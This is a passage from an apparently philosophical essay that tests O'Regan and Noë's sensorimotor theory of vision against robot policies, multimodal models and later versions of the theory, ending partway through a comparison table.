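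They wrote about systems from 2022 to 2024, and part of this is out of date. π0.7 can command the joints directly, and most of its robots carry out 50 commands a second. But because it works in chunks of 15 or 25 commands, new images affect what the robot does only two or three times a second, which is no faster than before.

In their argument about learning, Hoffmann and Patni compare a teleoperated robot to the kitten in Held and Hein's gondola. The person at the controls acts, while the robot is carried through the task and records what its cameras receive. They concede that the robot has one important advantage over the kitten, because its data can include the motor commands as well as the images if the operator uses the same controls as the robot will. But the robot still can't try actions and find out what they lead to, so Hoffmann and Patni expect it to learn inefficiently.

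The concession weakens the comparison considerably. The kitten's leg movements had no regular connection with what it saw, whereas the robot's record pairs each command with the images before and after it. The data from Xiaomi's handheld grippers is an intermediate case. It records how the gripper moved, but a person's muscles moved it, so the data contains no command that a robot could have issued.

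The operator's view also matters. Suppose she stands behind the table and can see that the cup's handle points left, but the robot's camera can't. The gripper will go left in the recording for no visible reason, and a policy trained to copy it will lack the information to choose the right direction. Hoffmann and Patni therefore recommend that the operator and the robot share the same first-person view. An operator might then lean the camera to one side to look for the handle, and the robot could learn to do so too.

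The complaint about inefficiency supports the view that the robot's own activity plays a contextual role, or perhaps an enabling one for some skills. It doesn't show that a robot fails to perceive if it has learned well from someone else's commands.

### Knowing what to do and what will happen

A policy can respond correctly to an image without having learned how its response will change the image. Suppose a gripper slides along a rail, and d is the distance in the picture from the gripper to a cup. The policy is a = d/2, so each command a moves the gripper half the remaining distance. If the cup is 16 centimetres away, the distance falls to 8, 4 and 2, and the gripper soon reaches the cup. The law relating commands to images is d′ = d − a, where d′ is the distance after the move, but the policy never computes d′.

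The difference shows up when the law changes. If a new motor moves the gripper four times as far for each command, then d′ = d − 4(d/2) = −d, and the gripper keeps swinging between 16 centimetres on one side of the cup and 16 on the other. A system that also predicted d′ would predict 8 but measure −16, so it would detect both the error and its size.

The imitation formula doesn't include the next image, so it trains only the first kind of knowledge. A trained policy might still pick up some of the second kind.

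π0.7 comes closer when it works with *subgoal images*. A separate model takes the current images and a short instruction, such as "open the fridge door", and draws how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The policy then chooses commands to get there. Ai and colleagues write that its task "essentially becomes an 'inverse dynamics' problem", that of working out which action leads from one picture to the other. If o′ is the later image, probability theory relates the two kinds of knowledge:

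p(a | o, o′) ∝ p(o′ | o, a) · π(a | o).

The left side is the inverse problem. On the right, π(a | o) is how likely the action is without a subgoal, and p(o′ | o, a) is what an action-conditioned world model predicts. A policy that solves the inverse problem well must therefore have learned something about how actions change images, at least for actions that are common in its data, but it may not be able to use this to predict anything. The model that generates the subgoals can't predict the effects of commands either, because it receives an instruction and no commands.

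WorldVLA also learned to predict the next image from the current one and an action. Yet its success rate fell from 79.1% to 0.3% when the camera was moved. WorldVLA had no wrist camera, and two other policies without one did almost as badly, so the drop is weak evidence that such predictions are useless. Still, there was little reason to expect them to help, because WorldVLA had learned to predict images from the old camera position, and a wrong prediction can help a robot only if the robot uses the error to correct itself.

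### Practice on its own trials

Some VLAs now learn partly from their own attempts, which moves them from the top right of the earlier table to the bottom right. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practice with rewards raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. *Find Something You Can't Do* lets a robot choose what to practise next, and one task can start from the result of another, so nobody has to reset the scene. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a policy that got better at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes by learning from its own trials, rewards and human corrections. The policy learned from these in batches, not while the robot was moving.

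Practice through reinforcement learning makes robots better at their tasks, but it doesn't automatically make them better at handling a new viewpoint. RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further reinforcement training, succeeded in 58.3% of attempts when the camera moved, compared with 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. If the camera stays in one place throughout the practice, even an active learner never experiences how things look from another position.

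A robot can also learn from practice done by others. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on records of π\*0.6's trials and of failed attempts by other policies, with each record labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When they ran π0.7, they prompted it for the highest quality and no mistakes. It performed about as well as the specialists that had practised, and it was faster at folding varied laundry and building boxes. It did worse when trained without the records of robots' own attempts. Records of failures can supply some of the data that Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents lacked.

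### Picking up a cup

Suppose a robot like π0.7's has one camera on a stand and another on its wrist. A cup stands 20 centimetres from the gripper, and someone tells the robot to pick it up.

O'Regan and Noë's first condition for vision is exploration governed by both apparatus-related and object-related sensorimotor contingencies. The wrist camera provides the apparatus-related kind, which V-JEPA 2-AC's fixed camera did not. When the wrist turns, the whole image shifts, whatever is on the table, and when the arm moves forward, the image flows outward. The wrist camera also provides the object-related kind. As the camera rises over the cup, the rim widens from a thin ellipse to a circle, and a handle behind the cup may come into view.

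It is harder to say whether the robot is exploring. It moves to grasp the cup rather than to find out about it, and imitation training rewards looking around the cup only if the demonstrators did so. If they often did, the policy may tilt the robot's wrist before grasping. That would be exploration of a sort if what the camera then recorded affected the grasp; otherwise the policy would only have copied the demonstrators' movement.

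The second condition is that the robot be tuned to these contingencies and be exercising its mastery of them. If someone nudges the cup, the next image shows it in a new place, and a good policy adjusts its reach. OpenVLA succeeded in only 23% of Kachaev and colleagues' tests in which objects moved during the attempt. Better visual features did not help. Older policies of this type therefore had at best a limited mastery, which worked only while the camera and the cup stayed roughly where they had been in the demonstrations. But O'Regan and Noë tie mastery to a system's normal surroundings, so a robot can fail when its camera is moved and still have the mastery it shows at its usual table.

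Working in chunks also means that π0.7 can act on outdated images. If it carries out 25 commands at 50 a second, they last half a second, during which an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second covers 10 centimetres. If someone slides the cup away just after the cameras supply their images, the gripper travels that distance towards where the cup used to be. π0.7 also computes its next chunk while the arm is moving, and its developers trained it to tolerate delays of up to 0.24 seconds. Some commands may therefore depend on an image that is 0.74 seconds old, and the arm moves about 15 centimetres in that time. A simple controller keeps the joints on course, but it doesn't use the cameras.

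Within a chunk, the robot is much like O'Regan and Noë's broken missile. Light from the cup still reaches its cameras but doesn't affect its movements. A sudden change can't attract its attention either, so what O'Regan and Noë call "grabbiness" is missing until the next images enter. If perceiving requires using mastery at every moment, the robot perceives the cup intermittently at most.

That seems too strict, because people also need a moment to correct a reach, and they don't think they stop seeing when they blink. A pick-up that takes three seconds includes about six sets of images, each of which can redirect the arm. A missile that checked its sights twice a second could still follow a slow aeroplane. This defence gets weaker as the chunk gets longer and the cup moves faster. At the extreme, a robot that took one picture and then carried out the whole grasp could not use new images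 to correct its movement.

For visual awareness, O'Regan and Noë also require the perceiver to use its exercise of mastery in thought and planning. π0.7 can work with a second model that uses the camera images to write the next step, such as "pick up the peeler". This second model does the planning, and the policy only moves the arm. Together they come closer to awareness, as long as what happens during the movement affects the plan. For example, if a cup slipped because the gripper had closed on its rim, the planner would have to detect this from the new images and write a new step, such as "pick up the cup by the handle".

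## Telling the senses apart in multimodal models

Many models now accept sound and text as well as images, and people naturally say that such models see the pictures and hear the sounds. Theories of the senses disagree about what makes something hearing, but receiving a sound file is not enough.

Macpherson, in *Individuating the Senses*, describes the senses as different ways of perceiving the world, and asks what distinguishes them and how many there could be. In 1838 the physiologist Johannes Müller proposed an answer that, according to O'Regan and Noë, still satisfies most scientists in some form. In its modern version, a sensation is visual because the signal travels along particular nerves from the retina to a particular part of the cortex. O'Regan and Noë object that tracing the signal's path doesn't explain why activity in that part of the cortex should amount to seeing rather than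 hearing. They think adding that the neurons use different chemicals or perform different calculations doesn't help, because someone would still have to explain why those differences make a sensation visual or auditory.

They propose that the senses differ in the laws by which movement changes the input:

| Movement | Effect on sight | Effect on hearing |
|---|---|---|
| The eyes turn | The image shifts and distorts | None |
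| The eyes blink | The image goes blank | None |
| The head turns | The image shifts | The time lag between the two ears changes |
| The body approaches the source | The image expands | The sound gets louder, but its pitch hardly changes |

They compare this to riding a horse and riding a motorcycle, which feel different because the rider does different things, not because each has a special essence. The laws in the table come mostly from the sense organ. Laws that come from the object overlap more between senses. Eyes and hands can both explore a jug's shape, for example, although a hand can close around the jug and doesn't need light.

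### A vessel with dead levers

The engineers of the scrambled underwater vessel sort out their panel by pressing levers, and a brain could use the laws of movement to tell its senses apart in the same way. Suppose the monster had also disconnected the levers. The engineers could still watch the panel, and might notice that some lights change smoothly together while others flicker in rhythm. They could sort the lights into groups, much as an agent could work out the layout of its eye from still pictures. But they couldn't find out how any group responds to a turn of the camera or a swing of an arm. O'Regan and Noë say that a difference in firing patterns doesn't in itself make any signal visual. A model that learns only from recordings is in the same position as the engineers with disconnected levers, and sorting its signals by source wouldn't amount to having several senses.

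### How pictures, sounds and words enter one model

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba with a separate encoder for each kind of recording:

1. A vision encoder turns images and video frames into codes.
2. A program converts sound into a *spectrogram*, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of each band of frequencies at each moment. An audio encoder turns this into about six codes per second.
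3. A third encoder processes sound from several microphones. It keeps the differences in strength and timing between channels, which carry information about a source's direction, distance and motion.
4. Small networks called adapters convert all these codes to the format that the language model uses for words.
5. The language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens in order of time, with written timestamps.

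Tencent's *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) replaces the separate encoders with one network. Only its thin input and output layers are specific to pictures or sound, and in a few layers a video frame can exchange information with the sound from the same instant. Tokens aren't labelled as picture or sound, because the input layers already give the two kinds codes that are easy to separate. *Omni-C* (2026) puts text through a shared encoder as well, again with a separate input layer for each kind of input.

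### None, one or several

On a strict reading of the sensorimotor account, a passive multimodal model has no senses. For O'Regan and Noë, a sense is a way of exploring, with its own laws for how movement changes the input. A model that receives a stored picture and a stored recording makes no movement that changes either, so it has neither sight nor hearing. This applies the argument against passive models to each input separately, and it has the same weak point, the assumption that only the perceiver's own movements count.

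One could also argue that the model has a single sense. Pictures, sounds and words all reach the language model as tokens in a sequence, and nothing the model does alters any of them. If senses differ only in their laws, and every input obeys the same law, there is nothing to divide them. (A crop tool would spoil this by giving images a law that text lacks.) Some engineers are trying to make the inputs even more alike. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) considers a model that draws its picture tokens and word tokens from one vocabulary. Before training, the expected squared distance between the average code of each kind is

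σ²d(1/A + 1/B),

where A and B are the numbers of tokens of each kind, d is the length of a code and σ² is the variance of each number in it. With 50,000 word tokens and 10,000 picture tokens, this is about 0.01% of σ²d, the typical squared distance of a single code from the average. With separate vocabularies there can be a further gap that doesn't shrink as the vocabularies grow. The formula describes codes that the program has just set at random, though, and training could pull them apart again.

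The single-sense verdict seems the weakest of the three. A completely paralysed person can't change what she sees or hears, yet she doesn't have one merged sense. O'Regan and Noë can say that she still knows how turning her head would change each. A model without that knowledge lacks what distinguishes her two senses, but nothing unites its inputs into one sense either, so the reasoning leads back to the verdict that it has no senses. Sharing an encoder doesn't change this, because wiring is irrelevant on the sensorimotor account.

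The case that multimodal models have several senses needs a different account of what a sense is. *Senses as Capacities* (O'Callaghan 2021) holds that each sense is a collection of perceptual capacities and involves a distinct type of information gathering. This account doesn't mention movement, so a defender of the models could use it. Cameras and microphones produce recordings with different patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, for instance, while a sung note contains evenly spaced frequencies. A model could learn these differences without moving, and then keep track of which information came from which device.

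*Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested whether models keep track of which information came from an image and which from text. The researchers paired pictures with captions that described something else, then asked what was in the picture or what was in the caption. The best of 11 models answered from the right source almost every time. Most newer models receive special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends, so the researchers removed these tokens and the word "caption", or swapped them. Swapping them made the models less reliable, but they still answered from the right source more often than the wrong one. If the models had relied only on these markers, the swap would have reversed their answers.

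The models could report what was in the picture in all these conditions, but without correct markers their answers about the caption fell to about chance. Only the marker distinguishes the caption from the other words in the prompt. When Hua and colleagues called the same words "text" instead of "caption", tampering with the markers had little effect on the one model they tested.

This is good evidence that the models distinguish pictures from words by something in the codes themselves. It is less clear that they use the traces left by the recording devices. A simple probe could separate image tokens from text tokens perfectly, but it did so before the language model had processed them, when only the image tokens had been through a vision encoder. The probe may therefore detect that difference in route rather than any trace of the device. If so, the models tell their inputs apart by the route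 they arrive on, as Müller thought people do.

### Whether the codes converge

If the codes for pictures and words became identical, the case for several senses might look hopeless. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these codes are becoming more alike. They found that as vision models trained on images and language models trained on text get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar. They suggest that all such models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

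Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it finds the ten others that the vision model codes most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that the language model codes most similarly. The score is the proportion of neighbours that the two lists share. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) got 0.135 with DINOv2 and a language model, which means the lists shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. When they searched 15 million pictures and captions for neighbours, the score fell to 0.008.

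Koepke and colleagues explain the fall with photographs of cars. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the large collections. Lengthening the captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. A smaller test with sound and text showed the same pattern.

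In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also showed that larger networks can score higher on many measures of similarity even when the pairs are shuffled so that each picture is matched with an unrelated caption. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure mostly disappeared, though near neighbours still matched across models. Koepke and colleagues reply that this match is also coarse, because the collection is so small that even the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of it.

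Other results are more favourable to convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same code, apart from a rotation, if the data depict one world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. The paper's small text encoder, which was not trained to predict the next word, aligned better with image models than a language model 660 times larger did. The incomplete match may therefore come partly from how developers train language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took the direction in a text-only model's code that makes that model more likely to produce a certain word, rotated it, and added it to some of the image tokens in a vision-language model. This changed which object the vision-language model reported in that part of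 the image. The overlap is therefore close enough for one model to use part of another's code.

But even complete convergence wouldn't show that a model has only one sense. A person can learn that a coin is round by looking at it or by running a finger round its edge. Her brain might use exactly the same code for "round" both times, even though she used two different senses. On the sensorimotor account, seeing and touching differ in how the input would have changed if she had moved. Separate codes wouldn't show that a model has several senses either, since different wiring could keep them separate.

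Similarity between codes also doesn't establish what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the *disjunction problem* from philosophy of mind to this question. If a code responds to horses and also to some cows at dusk, something has to determine whether it means "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk". Two models with matching codes would have the same ambiguity, so comparing them can't resolve it. The paper suggests looking at what a system does with a code in a task, which is closer to the sensorimotor approach.

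### A spoken word as a picture

Audio encoders often work from spectrograms, so the same recording can enter a model through its audio encoder or its vision encoder. Qwen's audio encoder receives one second of speech as a grid of about 100 columns and 128 rows. A program could turn that grid into an ordinary picture and give it to the vision encoder.

In *Seeing isn't Hearing*, Loakman, James and Lin (2025) gave vision-language models pictures of this kind for more than 4,000 spoken English words. The models had to choose the right transcription from four similar ones and rarely did better than chance, even after further training on such pictures. An earlier paper, *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers* (2024), reports more success at recognising recorded sounds, for which coarse features of the picture may be enough.

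The difficulty is understandable, because the axes of a spectrogram are time and frequency. Moving a pattern up in a spectrogram raises its pitch, but a vision encoder has learned from photographs to treat vertical shifts as unimportant, since a cat higher in the frame is still a cat.

On the sensorimotor account, a person sees the spectrogram, because it vanishes when she blinks and turning her head doesn't change any lag between her ears. This is true even if she is a phonetician who can read the word from it. The case is harder for those who think a model's senses depend on the recording device. A microphone recorded the word, which suggests hearing, but the model processes the spectrogram as a picture and can hardly use it as speech. They would do better to say that a sense depends on both the device and what the model has learned to extract from its recordings.

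### A sentence as pixels

*Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) gave models made-up facts as text, as a picture of the text and as synthetic speech. Inside small open models, it found no gap between text and either of the other forms when the speech was intelligible. Garbled speech produced a gap that could easily have been mistaken for a difference between reading and hearing.

In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one word with a picture of the thing it names lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, and replacing more words lowered it by around 20. The paper used pictures of the written words as a control and concludes that the visual format doesn't explain the drop. Models seem to read a word from pixels fairly easily, but to have more trouble using a picture of a dog in place of the word "dog".

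These results favour a common code for words, whatever form the words arrive in, but they don't show that typed text is a sense. No camera or microphone recorded the text, so it has no traces of a device for the model to learn. Someone who counts senses by device should therefore count the photographed page under sight and leave the typed copy out. A person sees both, because she has to look at a screen to read the typed copy.

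### A head that turns

Suppose a robot has a camera and two microphones on its head, 20 centimetres apart, and a kettle is whistling straight in front of it. When the head turns 30° to the left, the kettle's image slides to the right. The right microphone is now about 10 centimetres closer to the kettle than the left one, so the sound, travelling at about 343 metres per second, reaches it about 0.3 milliseconds earlier. If a shutter closes over the lens, the picture goes black and the whistle continues. If the robot rolls forward until it has halved its distance from the kettle, the image doubles in size and the whistle gets louder at nearly the same pitch.

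These laws distinguish sight from hearing in people. If the robot uses both, for instance by turning until the lag is zero and then keeping the kettle in the middle of the picture, there is good reason on the sensorimotor account to say it has two senses, even if a single shared encoder processes everything. Qwen's encoder for several microphones can use the same lag to estimate a direction, but when it processes a stored recording, it can't change the lag by turning.

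The statistical standard and the sensorimotor account agree in most ordinary cases, but they disagree if someone unplugs the robot's camera and plays a film of another kitchen into the same cable. The film has all the traces of a camera, so by the statistical standard the robot still has sight. But the picture no longer shifts when the head turns, and it no longer goes black when the shutter closes. On the sensorimotor account, the robot therefore isn't seeing its surroundings, and it could discover this by moving its head.

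People have tried the reverse case. Some devices for blind people turn a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. The signals travel along the nerves for touch, but they change with the camera's movements as a visual image would. O'Regan and Noë cite reports that users can have apparently visual experience in this way. If the reports are right, they count against Müller's view, and also against identifying a robot's senses by the encoder that receives the signal.

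## What each version of the theory says about these systems

The 2001 paper states its conditions for vision in terms of an animal and its brain, but it illustrates them with a missile and doesn't say that only living things can meet them. One of its authors, O'Regan, came to argue that engineers could build a robot that feels, while the other, Noë, tied perception more and more closely to living things. Other writers have made the theory stricter, or have kept its emphasis on movement but dropped the idea of mastery. The versions may therefore disagree about whether a given robot sees.

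### Machines in the 2001 paper

O'Regan and Noë apply their account of visual awareness to "a creature (or a machine for that matter)". They think that programming the sensorimotor contingencies into Block's laptop would not be enough to make it see, but that the laptop would probably be perceptually conscious if it also had understanding and a body that worked somewhat like a human one.

Block's laptop example is part of a wider complaint in *Behaviorism Revisited*, where he accuses the sensorimotor account of a form of behaviourism, the view that a system's mental states consist only in how its outputs depend on its inputs. He describes two computers that give the same answers to the same sums at the same speed, although one works in decimal and the other converts everything to binary and back. Because they compute differently, he concludes that behaviourism isn't true even of computers.

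O'Regan and Noë answer Block that experience depends on mastery of the contingencies, which can differ between two perceivers even when the contingencies are the same. When someone new to reversing goggles turns her head, her input changes exactly as it would for someone who has adapted to them, but their experiences differ. On O'Regan and Noë's account, a perceiver's brain must have sorted contingencies into categories, such as those of red and green, and must be using the fact that certain ones now hold. They compare this to what "an expert system or AI device" might do. So on their account a machine's internal processing matters to whether it perceives, and their reply to Block gives no reason to think that only a brain could do that processing.

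Another commentator, Schlesinger, describes a neural network that learned by reinforcement to track objects. It behaved as though it had internal representations of the objects, but had none. O'Regan and Noë also welcome this example, as a concrete instance of their idea. They hold that representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for seeing, which consists in how a perceiver uses information. This counts against treating the contents of a video predictor's codes as grounds for saying that it sees.

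Their position on zoom tools is less clear. They accept that a perceiver can recognise and classify things just by shifting attention, but they think experience gets its distinctive sensory quality partly from bodily movement. On this view, a zooming model might recognise a shop sign in roughly the way people do without having any sensory experience of it.

### Clark and Toribio's two objections

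In *Sensorimotor chauvinism?*, Clark and Toribio (2002) discuss a ping-pong robot that learns its own sensorimotor contingencies and uses them for simple goals, such as winning by only a few points. They use it to suggest that the theory might explain what visual experiences are experiences *of* without explaining why anything has them.

O'Regan and Noë replied that the robot is too simple and lacks intentions, concepts and language. That was a fair reply about a ping-pong robot from the 1980s, but it is much less convincing for a robot that combines a policy like π0.7 with a vision-language model that plans. Such a robot uses language, has something at least resembling concepts, and can fold laundry. They never say how much complexity is enough, so they would have to credit this robot with primitive visual experience or find something else that it lacks.

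The charge of chauvinism concerns small differences between bodies. Clark and Toribio imagine a being whose eyes jump between points slightly faster than ours. Some of its apparatus-related contingencies would differ from ours, so the theory seems to imply that things would look different to it. They see no reason to believe that every such difference affects experience. The same question arises for two otherwise identical robots if one's camera lens bends straight lines slightly more.

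O'Regan and Noë reply that whether the theory excludes other kinds of body depends on how coarsely the sensorimotor laws are described. If the description is coarse enough, using a device that turns a camera's picture into vibrations on the skin counts as a kind of vision, even though it doesn't involve the eyes. So a machine with a very different body could have experiences largely like ours. But they accept that physical differences bring differences in experience, and that only a creature with a body like ours could have exactly our sensorimotor contingencies. This answers the objection that the theory excludes other kinds of body, but they give no rule for choosing the level of description.

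Clark and Toribio suggest that only contingencies that reach the systems for memory, reasoning and planning may matter. Clark and Eilan (2006), in *Cognitive Complexity and the Sensorimotor Frontier*, similarly argue that the theory ties experience too tightly to sensorimotor skill and overlooks the barriers between the two.

In another commentary, the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale describes a patient, DF, with such a barrier. After damage to her ventral pathway, she couldn't tell a horizontal line from a vertical one, yet when she reached for an object, her hand turned to the right angle and opened to fit it. Goodale thinks she had no visual experience of shape. He adds that her case might support O'Regan and Noë, since they require a perceiver to use mastery in thought as well as in movement. A robot policy that runs without a planner is in a similar position, since it can fit its gripper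 to a cup but no part of it reasons about the cup's shape.

### O'Regan's dishwashing robot

O'Regan's book *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011) develops the requirement about thought. In a summary of the book, he describes two tiers of access. A driver who stops at a red light is using the fact that the laws characteristic of red currently hold. He consciously sees the red only if he also has access to his use of that fact. What the experience is like depends on features of contact with the real world, including bodiliness and grabbiness, as before, and also richness and "insubordinateness", meaning that the world can change the input regardless of what the perceiver wants.

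In a follow-up article, *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels*, O'Regan asks how far non-biological machines could have these capacities. The most detailed example is in his 2014 chapter, *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*. A dishwashing robot wipes plates with sponges, rather than sponges with plates, because it can detect that sponges are soft. It makes sensible use of the softness, but O'Regan says we would not ordinarily call it conscious of the softness. Displaying a message that it was checking for softness would not change this, because its dishwashing routine could produce the message automatically.

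The robot would have to know what it was doing in a wider context. While attending to the sponge, it should be able to shift its attention to the size of the plates, the sound of a television or the tiredness in its limbs. It might also consider that there are more dishes than usual today, or that reading a book would be more pleasant.

A vision-language model could easily write all this, since people have written so much about housework. A remark about tired limbs is poor evidence when the model would produce it regardless of the limbs' state. A better test would be to make one motor overheat, or turn up the television, and see whether the robot could shift its attention to the change, describe it correctly and reconsider what it was doing.

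O'Regan needs the upper tier because he thinks sensorimotor interaction is too common to be enough for feeling. Missile guidance systems, thermostats, plants and the immune system all interact with their surroundings in lawful ways, but he says that surely none of them feels anything. He denies that complexity or flexibility could make the difference, since an economy has both. He also rejects an appeal to emotion or arousal, because it would leave unexplained why those mechanisms produce feeling. Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian credentials?*, regards the absence of emotion as a gap in O'Regan's account, particularly in its notion of the self that a feeling robot would need.

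The upper tier ties consciousness to the capacity for thought. Newborn babies and many animals have limited capacities for thought, so O'Regan concludes that they are less conscious than adults and may not consciously feel pain as adults do, if at all. He calls this uncomfortable and says that we should find other reasons for giving babies anaesthetics. By this definition, a talkative robot with good sensors could also be more conscious than a baby, which most people would take as a sign that the definition leaves something out.

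### The consciousness-indicator report

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, treats meeting a sensorimotor requirement as one piece of evidence among many that a system is conscious. They draw 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. They think that the more of these properties an AI system has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious. They assume for the sake of argument that the right computations would be enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out.

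Butlin and colleagues' indicator for embodiment requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use this model in perception or control. The system does not need a physical body. They discuss three systems: PaLM-E, a language model that plans for robots; a simulated rodent that learned to control its own body; and AdA, a DeepMind agent that acts in simulated three-dimensional worlds. They judge AdA the most likely of the three to meet the indicator, even though only PaLM-E controlled real robots. They conclude that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that nothing obvious prevents engineers from building a system that has the indicators. A shorter article from 2025, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, defends the same general method.

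This indicator can rank later systems differently from the 2001 conditions. The indicator favours V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts the effect of each movement and uses the prediction to choose one, so it clearly has the required kind of model and uses it for control. π0.7 learned mainly which command to give and may have no usable model of the result. The 2001 conditions favour π0.7 because its camera is on its wrist, so its movements shift the whole view, as turning the head does. V-JEPA 2-AC's camera is fixed, so it models few systematic effects of this kind.

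### Perceivers that keep themselves going

Noë's *Out of Our Heads* (2009) connects mind with life. Noë thinks that even a bacterium swimming towards sugar has at least the beginnings of a mind, because it has needs and interests. Goddu, Noë and a third author continue this line of thought in their 2024 letter on language models. They attribute human learning to the differences that people need and want to make as "social, biological organisms", and they say that language models "do not really do anything at all".

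The letter is about knowledge and doesn't discuss robots or perception. Its strongest claim is hard to extend to a robot, because an arm that lifts a cup does something. Noë could still say that the arm does this for us and has no use of its own for the cup.

Taraborelli and Mossio (2008) explain the biological idea behind such views. On the enactive approach of Francisco Varela and others, a living system maintains its organisation through constant interaction with its environment, and perception is one aspect of this. Taraborelli and Mossio consider this emphasis on interaction substantially equivalent to the position of the 2001 paper. But the 2001 paper's own example of a missile shows that the two positions differ. A missile that tracks its target perfectly destroys itself, so its mastery does not serve to maintain it.

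*Sensorimotor Life* (2017), by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran, gives the most developed version of the biological approach. It builds on their earlier work, which separated several things that people had called sensorimotor contingencies. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, illustrates two of them with an infant whose arm is tied by a ribbon to a mobile. The ribbon creates a *constraint*, because physics determines how far a given pull moves the mobile, whoever pulls. The infant's own way of playing with the mobile is a *habit*. A habit that can go well or badly is a *coordination*, and a set of coordinations is a strategy.

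A crop tool or a generated street has many constraints, and a trained robot policy has something like habits. Di Paolo and his colleagues also ask what makes a habit go well or badly for the agent itself. They answer that an agent's habits form a network in which each helps sustain the others. For example, a violinist's bowing improves with practice, and better bowing makes her want to practise. If she stops, both decline, so she has something to lose by playing badly.

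A policy with frozen weights falls short of this standard because its skills don't depend on being used. It grasps cups as well after a year in storage as after a year of use. A robot that kept learning from its own attempts, and lost skills it didn't use, would come closer. The definition concerns how habits are organised, so it doesn't obviously require the robot to have cells or a metabolism.

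### Perceiving without knowledge

Radical enactivists deny that perceivers know the laws of sensorimotor contingency at all. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, agrees that sensorimotor contingencies determine the character of experience, but criticizes O'Regan and Noë for writing as if the brain judged, assumed and concluded things. The laws describe what perceivers do, but perceivers needn't consult or grasp them, just as a falling stone fits an equation without having mastered it.

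Hutto objects to the example of the broken missile. Those who proposed it credit the missile with an "ineffectual" mastery of its contingencies. Hutto asks why the missile, which still behaves in some regular way, doesn't instead have a sound mastery of a different set. He says we call it broken only because we know what its makers wanted. He thinks natural systems also have purposes, which come from the useful things their ancestors' parts did. Lungs can fail at their task, but nobody would explain this by saying they had lost their knowledge of how to breathe.

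Hutto and Erik Myin generalised the position in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), arguing that basic minds, including perceiving ones, have no representational content. If they are right, there is no reason to credit DINOv3 with perception because it encodes viewpoint, or to deny perception to a video predictor because it lacks knowledge of its own movements. The remaining questions are whether a system actually engages with its surroundings and whose ends this serves. Hutto's argument leaves open whether an artefact whose ends come from its designers could have experiences.

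O'Regan replies that if interaction alone were enough, thermostats and the immune system would qualify too. Requiring evolved ends would exclude thermostats, which have none, but not the immune system, which has them if anything does. Radical enactivists therefore seem to need a further condition.

### Gibson's contrast

Gibson also thought that perceivers explore, but his ecological theory doesn't give self-produced movement the same privileged role. As an observer moves, some relations in the light reaching her stay constant while everything else changes, and these *invariants* specify the layout of the scene. A passenger has access to the same invariants as a driver. This fits Gibson's early experiments, in which, as Bermejo and colleagues describe them, people who kept looking at a curved line came to see it as straighter without the active movement that Held considered essential.

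This makes Gibson's theory the most favourable of these to video models. He thought that a film shot with a moving camera shows viewers the layout of a place even though they can't look around it themselves. But he also emphasised active exploration. In his experiments on touch, people recognised cookie cutters far better when they felt them with their fingers than when someone pressed the cutters into their palms. He also held that perceivers pick up invariants directly, and would have disliked describing this as an encoder computing a code.

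### Stated and inferred verdicts

The authors have passed judgement mainly on imaginary or simple machines:

| Machine | Stated by | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | O'Regan and Noë | Has a kind of mastery | Adapts to how its movements shift the target's image |
| Guided missile, thermostat | O'Regan | Feel nothing | Interaction alone is not enough |
| Ping-pong robot | O'Regan and Noë | Not perceptually conscious | Skills too simple; no concepts or language |
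| Laptop with understanding and a human-like body | O'Regan and Noë | Probably perceptually conscious | Could have practical mastery and use it in thought |
| Dishwashing robot | O'Regan | Not conscious of softness | Doesn't know what it is doing in a wider context |
| Language model | Goddu and colleagues | Knows nothing | A tool that performs our tasks |

The verdicts in the next table are all inferences from what each version of the theory requires. The first column covers seeing and the second covers feeling. The planning agent is V-JEPA 2-AC with its arm and camera, and the robot policy is π0.7 with a wrist camera.

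| System | 2001 paper | O'Regan's later work | Noë's later work and *Sensorimotor Life* | Radical enactivism | Gibson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No: has never controlled its input | No: no bodiliness | No: no needs or self-sustaining habits | No: doesn't engage with its surroundings | Barely: a still picture reveals few invariants |
| Zooming vision-language model | Partly: can use the law of the crop tool, but can't reveal hidden sides | No: can describe what it is doing, but lacks grabbiness | No: zooms to answer our questions | Doubtful: engages only with a file | Barely: searches a picture that doesn't change |
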